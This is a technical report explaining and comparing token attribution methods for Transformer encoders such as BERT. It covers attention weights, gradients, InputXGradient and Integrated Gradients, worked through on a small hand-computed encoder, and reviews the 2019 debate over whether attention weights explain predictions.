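# Token attribution in Transformer encoders: attention, rollout, InputXGradient, ALTI and DecompX compared

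## The encoder layer and the question a token attribution answers

Token attribution explains a language model's output by giving each token (a word or a piece of a word) in the input text a score for how much it contributed to that output. This report covers Transformer encoders, which are neural networks that take in a whole text at once, represent each token as a vector, and revise those vectors layer by layer. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). After further training on labelled examples, BERT can classify texts, for instance film reviews as positive or negative.

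Someone who gets the answer "negative" may want to know which words produced it. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of recruiting, where explanations let people check that a model does not discriminate against protected groups. But attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The paper argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For Transformers, many of these assumptions concern which parts of the architecture a method takes into account, so the architecture needs to be described first.

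### Inside one layer

BERT places a special token, [CLS], at the front of every text and uses another, [SEP], to mark boundaries between sentences. A third, [MASK], hides words during pre-training, when BERT learns to guess them from their surroundings. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the sentence it belongs to. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, this sum has 768 coordinates and passes through 12 layers.

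Every layer follows the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Write x_i for the vector that enters the layer at position i. The layer first applies attention, which moves information between positions. BERT-base runs 12 attention heads in parallel, and each head uses its own learned matrices to turn every x_i into a query, a key and a value:

```
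q_i = x_i W_Q + b_Q      k_i = x_i W_K + b_K      v_i = x_i W_V + b_V
```

The dot product of q_i with k_j measures how well position j matches what position i's query picks out. The head divides it by √d_h, where d_h is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in BERT-base), because very large dot products would leave the next step with almost no gradient to learn from. That next step is the softmax, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to 1:

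```
α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d_h) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d_h)
```

These α_ij are the attention weights. They set how much of each value vector goes into position i. An output projection W_O then maps each head's result back to 768 coordinates, and the layer adds up the heads:

```
z_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h v_j^h W_O^h + b_O
```

A token therefore affects other positions through its value vector, which supplies content, and through its key, which helps set the weights. Since the weights sum to 1, a token whose key gives it more weight leaves less for the other tokens.

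The rest of the layer is:

```
y_i = LN(z_i + x_i)
f_i = act(y_i W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2
next x_i = LN(f_i + y_i)
```

The "+ x_i" is the residual connection, which carries the position's old vector forward without attention. Attention, the residual connection and the normalization around them form the attention block. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates two effects of this block, mixing in other positions and preserving the position's own input. LN is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ and adds a learned bias β.

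f_i is the output of the feed-forward network, two linear maps with an activation function between them. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero; BERT uses GELU, a smoother relative. The network works on each position separately, so it moves nothing between tokens, but it can amplify or suppress what attention has brought in. It also holds most of an encoder layer's parameters, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out in criticizing methods that leave it out. A second residual connection and normalization finish the layer.

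Most of these operations are linear, which makes credit easy to divide, because applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. The exceptions are the softmax, the division by the standard deviation, and the activation function. Several attribution methods handle an exception by freezing it, that is, treating it as multiplication by the constant it applied on this input. For example, once the standard deviation of the whole vector is known, each token's part can be divided by it, and the parts still add up exactly.

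### From [CLS] to a class score

BERT's classifier uses only the last layer's output vector at [CLS]. A word can therefore affect the decision only if attention carries information from it to the [CLS] position at some layer, directly or by way of another position.

The classification head has two layers in Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation, which describes a widely used implementation. A "pooler" applies a linear map and the tanh function, which squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier follows:

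```
s = tanh(x_CLS W_pool + b_pool) W_cls + b_cls
```

The vector s has one coordinate per class, and s_c is the class score, or logit, for class c. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the score, because a class's probability also changes when another class's score changes. The tanh is another non-linear step for a method to freeze, differentiate or leave out.

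### A small encoder to compute by hand

A much smaller encoder makes the methods comparable on the same numbers. It has one layer, one head and three tokens. C plays the part of [CLS], while a and b stand for ordinary words:

```
x_C = (1, 0, 0)      x_a = (0, 0.5, 1)      x_b = (2, −2, 0)
```

C's query is ln 3 times its first coordinate, which is 1, and each token's key is its third coordinate. Since d_h is 1, C's attention score for a token before the softmax is the product of the query and that token's key. Values copy the first two coordinates and drop the third, and the output projection changes nothing. The layer has a residual connection but no bias, normalization or feed-forward network.

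| Token | Attention score | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0) |
| a | ln 3 | 3 | 0.6 | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0) |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | (2, −2, 0) | (0.4, −0.4, 0) |
| Sum | | 5 | 1 | | (0.6, −0.1, 0) |

The residual connection adds C's own input:

```
output at C = (0.6, −0.1, 0) + (1, 0, 0) = (1.6, −0.1, 0)
```

The class score is the second coordinate of this output, so s = −0.1. The layer also produces outputs at a and b, but the classifier does not use them.

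Token a carries mild evidence for the class (0.5 in its second coordinate) and b carries strong evidence against it (−2). Token a also has a 1 in its third coordinate, a flag that attracts attention. The flag never enters a value vector, but setting it to 0 makes all three attention weights 1/3 and changes the class score to (0 + 0.5 − 2)/3 = −0.5. The flag therefore raises the score by 0.4, mostly by drawing weight away from b. A method that freezes the attention weights at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gives token a no credit for this increase. Much of the disagreement between the methods is about whether token a should get that credit.

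### Three questions under one name

Researchers use "attribution" for answers to at least three different questions.

A layer score, also called local attribution in the literature, measures how much a position draws on every other position in a single layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* uses the term context mixing for this.

One can ask how much of each input token reaches the final [CLS] vector. With a single layer, as in the small encoder, this is nearly the same as asking how much each of the layer's inputs contributes to its output, because those inputs are the input tokens. With 12 layers the two questions differ. By the ninth layer the vector at position 5 is a mixture of many tokens, so a high attention weight on position 5 need not mean that token 5 mattered. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) looked at individual sentences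 in a six-layer encoder and found that attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They explained this by the mixing of tokens.

One can also ask how much each token raises or lowers a given class score. A token's contribution to the [CLS] vector doesn't determine this, because the classification head may count that contribution for the class, count it against the class or ignore it. Suppose the small encoder had a second class whose score was the first coordinate of C's output, 1.6. With the attention weights frozen, b contributes +0.4 to that score and −0.4 to the original one, while a contributes 0 and +0.3. The encoder is the same in both cases. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to methods that stop at the [CLS] vector, since their attribution scores would stay the same however the classification head was changed.

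The last two questions both yield a whole-model attribution, or global attribution in the literature, meaning a score for each input token across all layers. Only an answer about the class score can tell a user why the model chose "negative" over "positive". The five main methods divide as follows:

- Attention weights address how much one position draws on another in a single layer, and count only the attention step.
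- Rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's method, estimates how much of each input token reaches the final [CLS] vector, using attention weights and a fixed allowance for the residual connection.
- InputXGradient, also written Gradient × Input, estimates how far each token pushes a class score, using the score's gradient.
- ALTI, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà's *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), estimates how much of each input token reaches the final [CLS] vector, using distances between vectors in each attention block.
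- DecompX computes how far each token pushes a class score, by splitting every vector into per-token parts and carrying the parts through the head.

So when ALTI and DecompX rank two words differently, neither need be wrong.

The symbols for all of this are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i, j | positions in a layer: i for the output, j for the input |
| t | a token of the original text |
| x_i^ℓ | the vector at position i after layer ℓ; x_t^0 is token t's input vector |
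| L | the number of layers |
| M_ij^ℓ | layer score: how much position i draws on position j in layer ℓ |
| R_t | how much of token t reaches the final [CLS] vector |
| x_{i←t}^ℓ | decomposed vector: the part of x_i^ℓ assigned to token t, such that the parts add up to x_i^ℓ |
| φ_t | token t's score for a given class |

### Gradients, signs and sums

The gradient of a class score gives the rate at which the score changes with each input coordinate. In the small encoder, raising a's second coordinate by 0.01 raises the class score by 0.006, so the gradient entry for that coordinate is 0.6. The entry for b's second coordinate is 0.2.

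The gradient measures sensitivity and leaves out the size of the input vector, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* criticizes. These two entries alone make a look three times as important as b, although b's coordinate is −2 and a's is only 0.5. InputXGradient multiplies each entry by its coordinate, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for a and 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 for b. Token a's flag also has a gradient entry, which runs through the softmax and takes more work to compute.

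The results 0.3 and −0.4 are signed scores, positive for a token that supports the class and negative for one that opposes it. Many methods give only the size of a token's effect. ALTI's scores are never negative, and practitioners often reduce a token's gradient vector to its length, which removes the sign.

With the attention weights frozen, the three tokens' contributions to the class score are 0 for C, 0.3 for a and −0.4 for b. They add up to the class score, −0.1, a property called conservation. Ali and colleagues also call this property "completeness", but Sarpong and Commey define completeness as adding up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. A baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, suggests vectors of zeros as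 the baseline for text. The two definitions agree in the small encoder, since three zero vectors give a class score of 0. They can differ in BERT, because its biases produce a nonzero score even when the input is all zeros.

Conservation puts the scores on a common scale, so a score of 0.3 means 0.3 units of the class score. Scores can still be useless when they conserve the class score, as −0.1, 0 and 0 would be here. Gradient-based scores do not always conserve it, and Ali and colleagues trace InputXGradient's failures of conservation in Transformers to the attention heads and layer normalization.

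### Faithfulness

Scores can be signed, conserve the class score and look sensible, but still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with its help because the more sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though every highlight is random. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

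The usual alternative is to intervene on the input. If an attribution correctly identifies the tokens that mattered most, hiding them should change the prediction. A masking test hides a method's highest-scored tokens together and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. A larger fall is evidence for the method. Ferrando and colleagues delete the tokens, while Modarressi and colleagues replace them with [MASK] to keep the text closer to BERT's pre-training data. A blank-out score, by contrast, comes from replacing one token at a time and is itself an attribution.

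Tests of this kind rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. They report the assumption without endorsing it. It fails in the small encoder because token a's flag helps determine how much weight b gets, so the effect of hiding both tokens is not the sum of the effects of hiding each. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, and would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and kinds of input, than declare a method unfaithful because of one counter-example.

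## Computing attributions from gradients

Gradient methods treat the whole encoder as one function that takes in the tokens' vectors and returns a class score. Backpropagation differentiates this function through every component, including the standard deviation that layer normalization divides by and the softmax, so a token can get credit for attracting attention. But a gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the input, so computing a token's contribution from it requires further assumptions.

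### Three ways to use a gradient

Choose a class c, run the text through the model to get the class score s_c, and run one backward pass. The pass yields a gradient vector for every token at once:

```
g_t = ∂s_c / ∂x_t
```

Here x_t is short for x_t^0, token t's input vector. In BERT-base, g_t has 768 entries, so every method must reduce a vector to one number per token.

Plain gradients use the size of g_t. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used them to find the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. They started from a linear model, w·x + b, in which the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function near a given input:

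```
s_c(x') ≈ s_c(x) + Σ_t g_t · (x'_t − x_t)
```

The gradient takes the place of the weights. For text, researchers usually reduce g_t to its L1 norm (the sum of its entries' absolute values) or its L2 norm (its length). *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the L2 norm is proportional to the largest change in the score that a small step of fixed length in the token's vector could cause.

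InputXGradient puts one particular change into the same expansion. If zeros replace token t's vector and the other tokens stay as they are, the predicted fall in the score is:

```
s_c(x) − s_c(x with x_t = 0) ≈ g_t · x_t = φ_t
```

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gave this interpretation for the case where a whole input is set to zero, and reported that multiplying by the input substantially improved saliency maps (images showing which pixels matter). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) credits the dot product of gradient and embedding to earlier work by Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas on identifying salient sentences.

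Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the gradient at the input by its average along a straight path from a baseline x' to the input:

```
φ_t = (x_t − x'_t) · ∫₀¹ ∂s_c/∂x_t at [x' + r(x − x')] dr
```

In practice, one runs a backward pass at each of m evenly spaced values of r and averages the results. With m = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the original formula for this average reduces to InputXGradient.

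### The small encoder, including its softmax

The class score in the small encoder is a weighted average of the tokens' second coordinates, plus C's second coordinate from the residual connection. With the attention weights frozen, the contributions were 0, 0.3 and −0.4. The full gradient also includes how the inputs change the attention weights through the softmax.

Raising C's attention score for token j shifts weight towards j and away from everything else. The class score then changes at the rate

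```
α_j × (second coordinate of j − weighted average of all second coordinates)
```

For token a this is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.36. The attention score is ln 3 × (C's first coordinate) × (a's third coordinate), and both coordinates are 1. So the gradient entries for a's flag and for C's first coordinate, which supplies the query, are both 0.36 × ln 3 = 0.396.

| Token | Input vector | Gradient vector | L2 norm of gradient | InputXGradient |
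|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 0, 0) | (0.396, 1.2, 0.022) | 1.264 | +0.396 |
| a | (0, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0.6, 0.396) | 0.719 | +0.696 |
| b | (2, −2, 0) | (0, 0.2, −0.417) | 0.463 | −0.400 |

The plain gradient ranks C first, mostly because of the 1.2 for C's second coordinate. This entry measures how the output would change if that coordinate grew, but the coordinate is 0 and contributes nothing. InputXGradient multiplies each gradient entry by its input coordinate, which removes both the 1.2 and b's −0.417, the effect of giving b a flag it does not have.

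The InputXGradient scores add up to 0.691, which is 0.791 more than the class score of −0.1. This surplus is exactly twice 0.396 before rounding. It arises because the attention score is a product of two inputs. Setting either the query or the flag to zero would remove the flag's effect, and InputXGradient credits each with the whole effect, once through C's query and once through a's key.

Each score is a reasonable estimate of how much the class score falls when that token's vector is replaced by zeros, although the scores fail as shares of a total. Zeroing C's vector lowers the class score by 0.4, against a predicted 0.396. Zeroing b's raises it by 0.4, exactly as predicted, and zeroing a's lowers it by 0.567, against a predicted 0.696.

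Ali and colleagues derive the same double count for attention heads in general. If the queries and keys have no biases, the surplus from one output position is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the attention scores and the attended vectors' contributions to the class score. The surplus is positive when a head attends most to the tokens that favour the class, as here. It is zero only when the two are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because both depend on the same token vectors. They also compared InputXGradient totals with output scores in two trained Transformers. The totals tracked the scores poorly for film reviews and were almost anticorrelated with the scores for images of handwritten digits.

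### Saturation

A gradient can also understate a token's contribution. Suppose token a's flag were 5 instead of 1. Its attention weight would rise to 243/245, or about 0.992, and the class score to 0.488. Setting the flag to 0 would lower the score by 0.988, to −0.5. Yet the flag's part of InputXGradient would be only 0.067, because the softmax is saturated and a small change in the flag barely changes a weight that is already close to 1. Once the flag dominates, increasing it further therefore reduces its attribution.

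*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates the problem with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so InputXGradient is also 0, even though moving from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

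This is completeness at work. The average gradient along a path, times the distance travelled, must recover the change in the function, so the scores add up to s_c(x) − s_c(x'). For the small encoder with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients must therefore add up to −0.1 − 0 = −0.1. Computing the integrals gives:

| Token | InputXGradient | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|
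| C | +0.396 | +0.135 |
| a | +0.696 | +0.345 |
| b | −0.400 | −0.579 |
| Sum | +0.691 | −0.100 |

(The rounded entries in the last column miss the total by 0.001.) The score with the largest absolute value is now b's instead of a's. Near the baseline the query and the flag are both small, so the three attention weights are each close to 1/3. Over the whole path b's weight averages 0.290, compared with 0.2 at the actual input, and b's score is −2 times that average. The Integrated Gradients score for b therefore partly reflects inputs in which a's flag is weaker than it really is. That isn't wrong, but the score describes the whole path from zero, which someone interested only in this input may not want.

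The original paper justified the straight path with axioms, arguing that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. The Shapley approach, which averages over the orders in which inputs could change from baseline to actual value, also meets the original axioms, though it does not use a single path. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley approach gives each input 1/2. The original paper calls a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

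### Why signed scores vanish at BERT's first normalization

BERT sums each token's word, position and sentence vectors, then applies layer normalization to the sum before the first layer. Code that takes gradients "at the embeddings" may take them before this normalization, where InputXGradient does not work at all.

Multiply a vector by 2. Its deviations from the mean double and so does its standard deviation, so the normalized vector stays the same. If e_t is the summed embedding of token t, the class score therefore does not change when e_t becomes c·e_t for any positive c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

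```
0 = d/dc s_c(c·e_t) = e_t · ∂s_c/∂e_t
```

The right-hand side is token t's InputXGradient score. BERT normalizes each position separately, so the result holds for every token, regardless of the rest of the network.

For example, suppose token b's vector, (2, −2, 0), goes through a layer normalization, and the score is the second coordinate of the result, −1.22. The gradient of the score with respect to the unnormalized vector is (0.102, 0.102, −0.204). Multiplying this by the vector entry by entry gives 0.204, −0.204 and 0, which sum to zero.

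Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues show that the total before a normalization is then ε/(ε + Var) times the total after it, where Var is the variance of the vector's coordinates. When the variance is 0.01 and ε is 10⁻¹², the default in Hugging Face's BERT, this factor is about 10⁻¹⁰, well below the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

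Because of the centring step, adding the same number to every coordinate does not change the normalized vector, so the entries of a token's plain gradient also sum to zero, as in 0.102 + 0.102 − 0.204 = 0. Their signed mean is therefore zero, whatever the value of ε. Neither result applies to norms, which discard the signs before adding.

LayerNorm also causes a problem for Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. Every point on the path is a scaled copy of the input, so the class score stays constant along nearly all of it and changes only where the scaled variance is comparable to ε. For a vector whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens at a scale factor of around r = 10⁻⁵, which a thousand evenly spaced steps would miss. The exact integral still satisfies completeness, but the computed sum does not. The original paper recommends comparing the sum of the scores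 with the change in the output, which would reveal the error.

Taking the gradient at the word vector alone, before BERT adds the position and sentence vectors, does not help much. Hugging Face's implementation lets users supply embeddings at this point. The gradient there is the same as for the sum, so the three vectors' scores must still add up to zero. A word's score is therefore minus the combined score of its position and sentence vectors, a number with no obvious use.

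It is better to compute InputXGradient after the first normalization, at x_t^0, the vector that enters layer 1. Individual tokens can have nonzero signed scores there, because changing the length of one token's vector changes how it compares with the others. The total is still unreliable because the first attention block ends in another normalization. Ignoring ε, rescaling the input to that normalization doesn't change its output, so the scores of everything that enters it sum to zero. The sum over tokens therefore comes only from the softmax route and bias terms, and does not measure the class score. Fixing this requires changing the backward pass, as Ali and colleagues do by freezing the attention weights and the standard deviation.

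A little experimental evidence suggests that the location matters. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attributions from one translation model into the attention of a smaller model and measured how much the smaller model's translations improved. Multiplying gradients by a layer's activations gave larger and more consistent gains than InputXGradient or Integrated Gradients. However, their models were encoder-decoders, and an attribution can help a second model translate without being faithful to the first.

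### Reducing each vector to a number

Papers use the name InputXGradient for several reductions. Ferrando and colleagues multiply gradient and embedding entry by entry, then take either the L2 norm of the products or the mean of their absolute values, both of which remove the sign. In the small encoder, the L2 norm is 0.396 for C, 0.496 for a and 0.4 for b. Token b therefore appears to support the class about as strongly as C, although the signed sum shows that b opposes it.

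Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested how much such details matter. They inserted made-up tokens into film reviews and online comments so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token determined the label; in another, that token mattered only if a second one was also present; and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. A BERT classifier trained on a mixture of original and altered texts got at least 99.7% of the altered test examples right, while a model trained only on the original texts scored 50%. The inserted tokens must therefore have driven the first model's predictions, so a good attribution method should rank them first.

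The table gives precision on BERT across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that were inserted. The Integrated Gradients rows use the class score as the target.

| Method | Reduction | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | L1 or L2 norm | .87 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | signed mean | .34 | .46 |
| InputXGradient | signed sum | .29 | .59 |
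| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | signed sum | .29 | .59 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] baseline | signed sum | .47 | .99 |
| Integrated Gradients, [PAD] baseline | signed sum | .14 | .79 |

The same gradient vectors give nearly perfect results when reduced to scores with a norm, but poor results with a signed mean. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking BERT for simple shortcuts, although others had judged it unsuitable because it has no sign.

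The results at the first normalization may explain the poor rows, if the gradients were taken before it. The signed mean would then be only rounding error, and so would the signed sum for InputXGradient. Rounding error tends to be larger where the gradient is larger, but its sign is arbitrary, so an important token would rank near the top about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. This fits both the precision values around .4 and the depth of the rankings. On the comments data, finding all the inserted tokens took going down 43 to 74 places on average with the signed mean, and only one or two with a norm. Zero-baseline Integrated Gradients matched InputXGradient in all nine cases, with either 100 or 1,000 steps, as one might expect when the output is flat along almost all of the path.

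This is an inference from the numbers. Bastings and colleagues themselves suggest that norms did much better on BERT than on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, because BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. On the LSTM the pattern was nearly reversed. InputXGradient reached 1.00 on all three single-token shortcuts, while norms stayed near .5 on the two-token ones. So the advantage of norms holds for BERT and perhaps for similar models. The experiment also used a single training run and tested only which tokens mattered, not the direction of their effect.

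Later work has continued to use both kinds of reduction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sums the L1 norms of a source's tokens as a baseline. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported whichever did better. They chose these norms because their values for the parts of a word add up to a value for the whole word.

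Signed sums are still used when the direction of a token's effect matters. *ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses signed InputXGradient scores to compare 239 language models by how they depend on their input, partly because the method needs only one forward and backward pass per example. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) sums the entries of Integrated Gradients and checks the signs by removing tokens. Removing the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened two models' preference for the desired answer, and removing those with the most positive scores weakened it. The two were Llama and Qwen models, in which the embedding enters a residual connection without being normalized first, so the zero result for BERT does not apply to them.

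### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores to probabilities when generating images typical of a class, because a class's probability also depends on the other classes' scores. But a user may want to know how a class compares with the others.

For some models the choice makes no difference to the ranking. If a two-class model turns a single score s into a probability p with the sigmoid function, then

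```
∂p/∂x_t = p(1 − p) × ∂s/∂x_t
```

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every token, so it doesn't change how plain gradients or InputXGradient rank the tokens. It shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, which is saturation again. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path on which p(1 − p) varies, so the ranking can change. Bastings and colleagues found that, with a [MASK] baseline and 100 steps, switching from logit to probability lowered precision on the single-token shortcut from .99 to .80 for long film reviews and from .69 to .27 for the comments.

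To explain why a model chose "negative" over "positive", one can also attribute the difference between the two class scores. For language models, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) subtracts the score of an alternative word from that of the chosen word before differentiating. Subtracting first matters when attributions are gradient norms, because the norm of a difference generally does not equal the difference of the norms. When the probabilities come from a softmax over exactly two classes, the gradient of the chosen class's probability is proportional to the gradient of the score difference, so both targets give the same token ranking.

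### Choosing a baseline

Text has no obvious baseline for Integrated Gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends an all-zero embedding by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero should represent the least important input. This argument fails for BERT's summed embeddings because the first layer normalization discards their length.

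Ferrando and colleagues instead use a baseline that replaces every word with [MASK] and keeps [CLS] and [SEP] in place, and they take 100 steps. Because the path no longer consists of scaled copies of the input, the normalized vectors change gradually along it. With the class score as the target, this baseline beat the zero baseline in seven of the nine cases in the shortcut experiment and tied in the other two. It still scored below the L2 norm of a plain gradient in eight of the nine, and it required a hundred times as many backward passes.

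The number of steps is easier to choose than the baseline. The original paper found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the true change in output, but used up to 1,000 for a translation system. Users can check this sum to see whether they took enough steps, but not whether [MASK] was a better baseline than [PAD], since the scores satisfy completeness relative to whichever baseline is used. Arras and colleagues left Integrated Gradients out of their comparison partly because nobody knows the right attribution in ordinary use, so there is nothing to tune the baseline against.

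## Scoring one layer with attention weights and vector norms

A gradient passes through the whole encoder at once, so it does not show what any single layer did. For the layer score M_ij, the cheapest candidate is the attention weight, which the model computes anyway. Users commonly average it over a layer's heads:

```
M_ij = (1/H) Σ_h α_ij^h
```

H is the number of heads. The [CLS] row gives one score per token, which is easy to display as a heatmap over the text. These scores are never negative and are the same for every class.

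In the small encoder, the scores are 0.6 for token a and 0.2 each for b and C, even though b is the strongest evidence in the text and C's value vector adds nothing to the class score.

### The dispute of 2019

The best-known experiments on attention as explanation used recurrent encoders, such as LSTMs, which produce a hidden vector for each word in turn. A single attention layer computes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier takes the average as input.

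Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They trained bidirectional LSTMs on ten datasets, including film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, and found that neither held consistently.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than attention did with either. When a simple encoder that processes each word separately replaced the LSTM, τ between weights and gradients rose to between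 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the recurrent encoder, whose hidden vectors can each depend on every word, caused the low agreement.

"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) kept the hidden vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, even where one word had held a large weight. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the prediction was nearly the same. In records of patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words decide those cases.

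Such alternatives are easy to find in the small encoder. Its class score is 0.5 times a's weight minus 2 times b's weight. Weights of 0.95, 0 and 0.05 on C, a and b therefore give −0.1, the same score as weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, instead erased items by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. Erasing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one. But in their hierarchical recurrent models, which typically attend to ten or fewer sentences, neither erasure changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases.

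They also erased items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with erasing them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing words before attention makes the weights less reliable.

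The same thing can happen with three tokens. Suppose the small encoder chooses its class when the score is above 0. Erasing a, which has the most weight, leaves C and b with weights of 0.5 each and gives a score of −1, so the decision stays negative. Erasing b gives a score of 0.375 and flips the decision, although b had a third of a's weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the altered weights. The attention layer and the classifier learn together, so weights inserted by hand do not come from a trained model. For example, the small encoder's queries and keys never produce 0.95, 0 and 0.05 for this text. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 tokens, and many sets of 179 weights can lead to the same single output.

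"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested how models performed when all attention weights were forced to be equal. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. The paper excluded both news datasets from its later experiments because a task that a model can do without learned attention weights is a poor test of whether attention explains its predictions.

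They next trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights, instead of searching for new weights for each text separately. This also worked, though the weights differed less. To test whether the weights held any information about the words, they imposed the weights on a small network that processes each word on its own. The table gives that network's F1. SST and IMDb are film-review datasets.

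| Weights imposed on the small network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | .404 | .873 | .812 | .863 |
| Learned by the small network | .699 | .920 | .817 | .888 |
| From the original LSTM | .753 | .931 | .824 | .905 |
| From the imitating model | .503 | .932 | .592 | .700 |

The original weights beat equal weights in every case, and the imitating model's weights did worse than equal ones on both film-review datasets, so trained attention weights are not arbitrary. But weights can be useful to a second network without faithfully explaining the first one's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their imitating models should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. Their reply also doesn't undermine most of Serrano and Smith's evidence. Erasure, too, inserts weights that training did not produce, but it keeps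 the remaining weights in proportion and tests the ranking that a heatmap suggests.

### From recurrent models to encoders

None of these three papers tested a Transformer. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently, so their percentages are weak evidence about BERT. Jain and Wallace did test the scaled dot product that Transformers use to compute attention weights, though, and got comparable results.

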